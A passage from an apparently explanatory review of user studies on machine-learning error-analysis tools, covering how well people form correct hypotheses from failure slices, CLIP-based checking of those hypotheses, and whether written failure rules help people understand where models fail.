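
| Source of slice | Correct hypotheses | Average number of matching photographs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's was not, although its slices were significantly easier to describe than the random ones. If Johnson and colleagues had measured only ease of description and the number of matching photographs, as earlier studies did, they would have concluded that PlaneSpot and Domino were equally good. But about half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong, compared with about a quarter of those from Domino's.

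Participants who saw random mistakes answered correctly 35% of the time. Some of these correct answers may have come from general knowledge, since anyone could guess that a network will struggle with objects that are small or partly hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model could list many of a detector's weaknesses from a description of its task. A group of participants who saw no mistakes would have shown how much the slices added to such guesses.

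### Easy to describe, but wrong

Johnson and colleagues also found no significant link, for Domino and PlaneSpot slices, between how many of a slice's photographs a description fitted and whether the description was correct (correlation 0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices.

About 85 hypotheses are too few to rule out a weak link, but the result still shows that a developer shouldn't trust a description just because it fits the slice well. The slice may be an unrepresentative sample of the photographs that fit its description, as with Plumb and colleagues' zebras.

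The task may have made this mistake more likely. Participants were asked to write a description that fitted as many photographs in the slice as possible, not one that separated the network's mistakes from its correct answers. They saw 40 random photographs of each object at the start but could not search for more examples of what they had described. One participant asked for such a search to find out how good the description was.

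On the questionnaire, participants also estimated the network's accuracy on the kind of photograph they had described and rated their confidence in the estimate. These answers could have shown whether people knew when they were likely to be wrong, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Different readings of the same slice

Participants often disagreed about what a slice showed. For the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, Johnson and colleagues had two annotators judge whether the descriptions meant the same thing:

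| Agreement among the three participants | Slices |
|---|---|
| All gave the same description | 25% |
| Two agreed | 45% |
| All gave different descriptions | 30% |

All three participants described one PlaneSpot slice as broccoli on pizza, for example, while another slice produced three unrelated answers.

Whether two descriptions mean the same thing is also a matter of judgement. The researchers counted a pair as the same if either annotator thought so, which gave 48 matching pairs out of 120. The annotators disagreed about 22 of these, so only 26 pairs, or 22%, would have counted if both had to agree. The table therefore probably understates how much the participants differed.

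Two people who disagree about a slice can both be right. A network could do badly both on broccoli covered in cheese and on broccoli in dim restaurants, and one slice could contain examples of both. In an early trial that let participants write freely, they often named two problems for one slice, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes beside a striped animal. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several readings of the same slice. This is a good idea if the team then tests each one, but a developer working alone would usually see only one reading.

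### How reliable are these results?

The study's 180 hypotheses come from only 15 people and 60 slices, and hypotheses about the same slice are likely to be right or wrong together. The statistical test treated every hypothesis as independent evidence, which probably made the results look more certain than they are. Domino's high score could also depend on a few particularly clear slices.

The 51% share of correct hypotheses is also uncertain because 44 hypotheses were omitted. It would be 39% if all 44 were wrong and 63% if all were right.

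The method of checking hypotheses matters even more. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views of an object first, and these are usually easy for the network. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. If a participant described a kind of broccoli photograph on which the network was 60% accurate, the main analysis would count the hypothesis as correct because 60% is 28 points below 88%, even though the network does slightly better on these photographs than on broccoli in general. With skis, a correct hypothesis could be counted as wrong, because the network was only 62% accurate on the best matches but 74% accurate overall.

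Johnson and colleagues used the best matches for comparison because they had also used CLIP to find photographs for each hypothesis, and they wanted both samples to have the same bias. They then tried two alternatives. One compared each hypothesis with all photographs of the object. The other did the same but also changed the search, ranking a photograph by how much better it fitted "a giraffe with zebras" than simply "a giraffe". The share of correct hypotheses changed a great deal:

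| Source of slice | Main analysis | Compared with all photographs | Compared with all photographs, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In a smaller comparison of five hypotheses, the network was 47% accurate on photographs from the original search and 30% accurate on those from the new one. Every photograph in both samples fitted the description, so the choice of search alone changed accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as the 20-point threshold for counting a hypothesis as correct.

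The three sources ranked in the same order throughout, and Domino always did significantly better than random mistakes. This is good evidence that Domino helps, but developers can't use the study to predict how often they will reach a correct conclusion. "Between a third and two thirds" is a fairer summary of the overall result than 51%.

All three analyses may still favor Domino. The researchers used CLIP to search for photographs, and Domino also uses it to form its groups, so the search may have returned the same photographs that Domino had grouped together. The paper describes the matching photographs as a new sample, but they came from the same collection as the slices, and it doesn't mention leaving out the 20 that participants had already seen. A repeat of the study should search a separate set of photographs, or have people label all of them.

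The results may also not apply to experts who know their data well. Doctors might describe groups of X-rays more accurately than these students described everyday photographs. They might also be more confident in a plausible but false explanation.

### Does a written rule remove the guesswork?

A rule such as "rainy and dark" avoids two of the problems that Johnson and colleagues found. It describes what the photographs have in common, and its error rate covers all the photographs that match it, including those the classifier got right. This is the best argument for using methods such as SliceLine and PRIME instead of showing people groups of mistakes.

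The advantage is smaller with Barlow, because a person still has to name each feature. The crowd workers' descriptions suggest that different people may name the same feature differently.

People can interpret even ordinary words differently. Johnson and colleagues had to write guidelines before they could check "people feeding a giraffe". They required at least one person in the photograph, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. A developer who reads "dark" in a failure rule needs similar guidelines, because the tagger may apply the word to an unlit tunnel at noon while the developer is thinking of night.

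Readers can also misunderstand how a rule's conditions combine. *RuleMatrix* (2018) describes a tool that displays a neural network's decision rules in a grid. In its user study, participants answered questions about a diabetes classifier using a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold at once. The same mistake with a failure rule could lead a developer to collect the wrong data. The invented traffic-light detector misses 40% of the signals when it is rainy *and* dark, but only 14% when it is rainy *or* dark. A developer who read "and" as "or" would collect photographs of scenes like the 370 in the test set that are rainy or dark, although the serious problem is limited to the 80 that are both.

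### Rules compared with other explanations

Several studies have compared rules with other forms of explanation, but they mostly concern how a system reaches its answers, not where it fails. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples in a system that advises people on managing diabetes. The rules seemed to help participants identify the factor that had decided a piece of advice, but neither rules nor examples taught them to predict what the system would do. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), both kinds of explanation often led people to rely more on the system's answers even when those were wrong, and did not significantly improve their performance at the task.

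Judging failure rules by how convincing they seem is risky, because a clear rule can make readers more certain without making them more accurate.

People's opinions of explanations also depend on the task. An earlier survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), describes a study in which people trusted rules more than examples when they had to make decisions, but trusted examples more in a simplified substitute task. Rules and examples both improved the joint performance of people and the system, with no significant difference between them, so knowing which one people trusted more would not have predicted performance.

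Rules may also be harder to remember than to use. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared rules with weights, which show how much each feature contributes to an answer. Participants given rules did significantly better when they could see them than when they couldn't, while those given weights did about equally well either way. Weights worked better than rules on a wine dataset, at least after the explanations were removed, but rules worked better on a mushroom dataset while participants could see them. The researchers suggest that the mushroom rules may have been easier partly because they came from a slightly smaller decision tree.

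This result supports Barlow's limit of three questions in a row. It also suggests that engineers should keep a failure rule on screen while choosing photographs, rather than rely on memory. However, the study tested how well people understood a model's ordinary answers. Remembering only "rainy and dark" is also much easier than learning a whole tree.

### Predicting a language-model judge

The GloVE study shows that usefulness and understanding can differ widely. Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their organisation to predict whether a language-model judge would label each of ten prompts harmful. One group received GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's word-based rules.

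The group with GloVE's rules was right 60% of the time and the other group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, the difference is about two predictions out of 90. Participants still rated GloVE higher on every measure of satisfaction, and significantly higher for usefulness. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the explanations and plan to simplify them.

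Simpler wording may not be enough for people to make correct predictions. The prompts came from XSTest, where GloVE's rules often disagreed with both judges, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many wrong predictions. The study also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either set of rules helped, and 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

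### What recent user studies measure

Most recent studies of error-analysis tools still measure preferences or confidence. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to use HiBug and HiBug2 to find weaknesses in a classifier of bear species. All four preferred HiBug2 for the coherence, range and usefulness of its slices and for the experience of using it. But a slice counted as easier to interpret if it matched the participants' expectations of where a classifier would fail. By that standard, an obvious slice such as "blurred bears" could score higher than a surprising one that revealed an unknown fault.

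*CLEAR* (2025) describes a tool that finds recurring problems in language models' answers. Its questionnaire asks participants how much they trust the results and whether the tool makes them confident that they understand the model. Someone who believes a false explanation could give high ratings on both questions.

Other studies use tasks with right and wrong answers, but the tasks concern individual mistakes. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 16 participants examined a language model's written reasoning to decide whether it was wrong, where the error began and why. One participant, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI, traced a wrong answer back to the step that caused it. She also noticed that the model kept returning to earlier digits to correct them, but she would need to examine many more pieces of reasoning to know whether it does this regularly.

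*MUSE* (2026) describes an assistant that warns people when an AI agent may have made a mistake in analysing data. The researchers found that 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes were unverified assumptions about how the data was organised. This is close to a failure pattern, but the researchers identified it themselves. The reported measures for participants were whether they completed their tasks, how confident they were in the results and how they responded to particular warnings.

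SemSlicer, by Yang and colleagues, may be the closest existing tool for checking one's own conclusions. Johnson and colleagues recommend a tool that also shows people examples that contradict their hypothesis, because searches usually return the examples that fit it best. For "the detector fails in snow", such a tool would show the snowy photographs in which the detector found the sign. Neither proposal has much evidence yet, because the SemSlicer study had only one participant and Johnson and colleagues did not build the tool they describe.

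A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that gave people failure rules and checked whether their conclusions about the model were correct. It is therefore unknown whether people reach more accurate conclusions from a rule such as "rainy and dark" than from the photographs it is based on, though there are good reasons to expect it.

Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could show one group the rule, another the missed traffic lights, and a third both. They could then ask each group whether the detector does unusually badly in rain during the day (it doesn't; it misses 6.7% of the signals, a slightly smaller share than in dry daylight) and whether it misses most of the signals when it is rainy and dark (it doesn't; it finds 48 of 80). They could also ask whether more photographs of rain alone would fix the problem. The table doesn't answer that question,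 so a careful reader should say that the rule doesn't settle it. The study should also include some false rules, just as Adebayo and colleagues included normal models in their tests of heatmaps, to find out whether people can reject a bad diagnosis.
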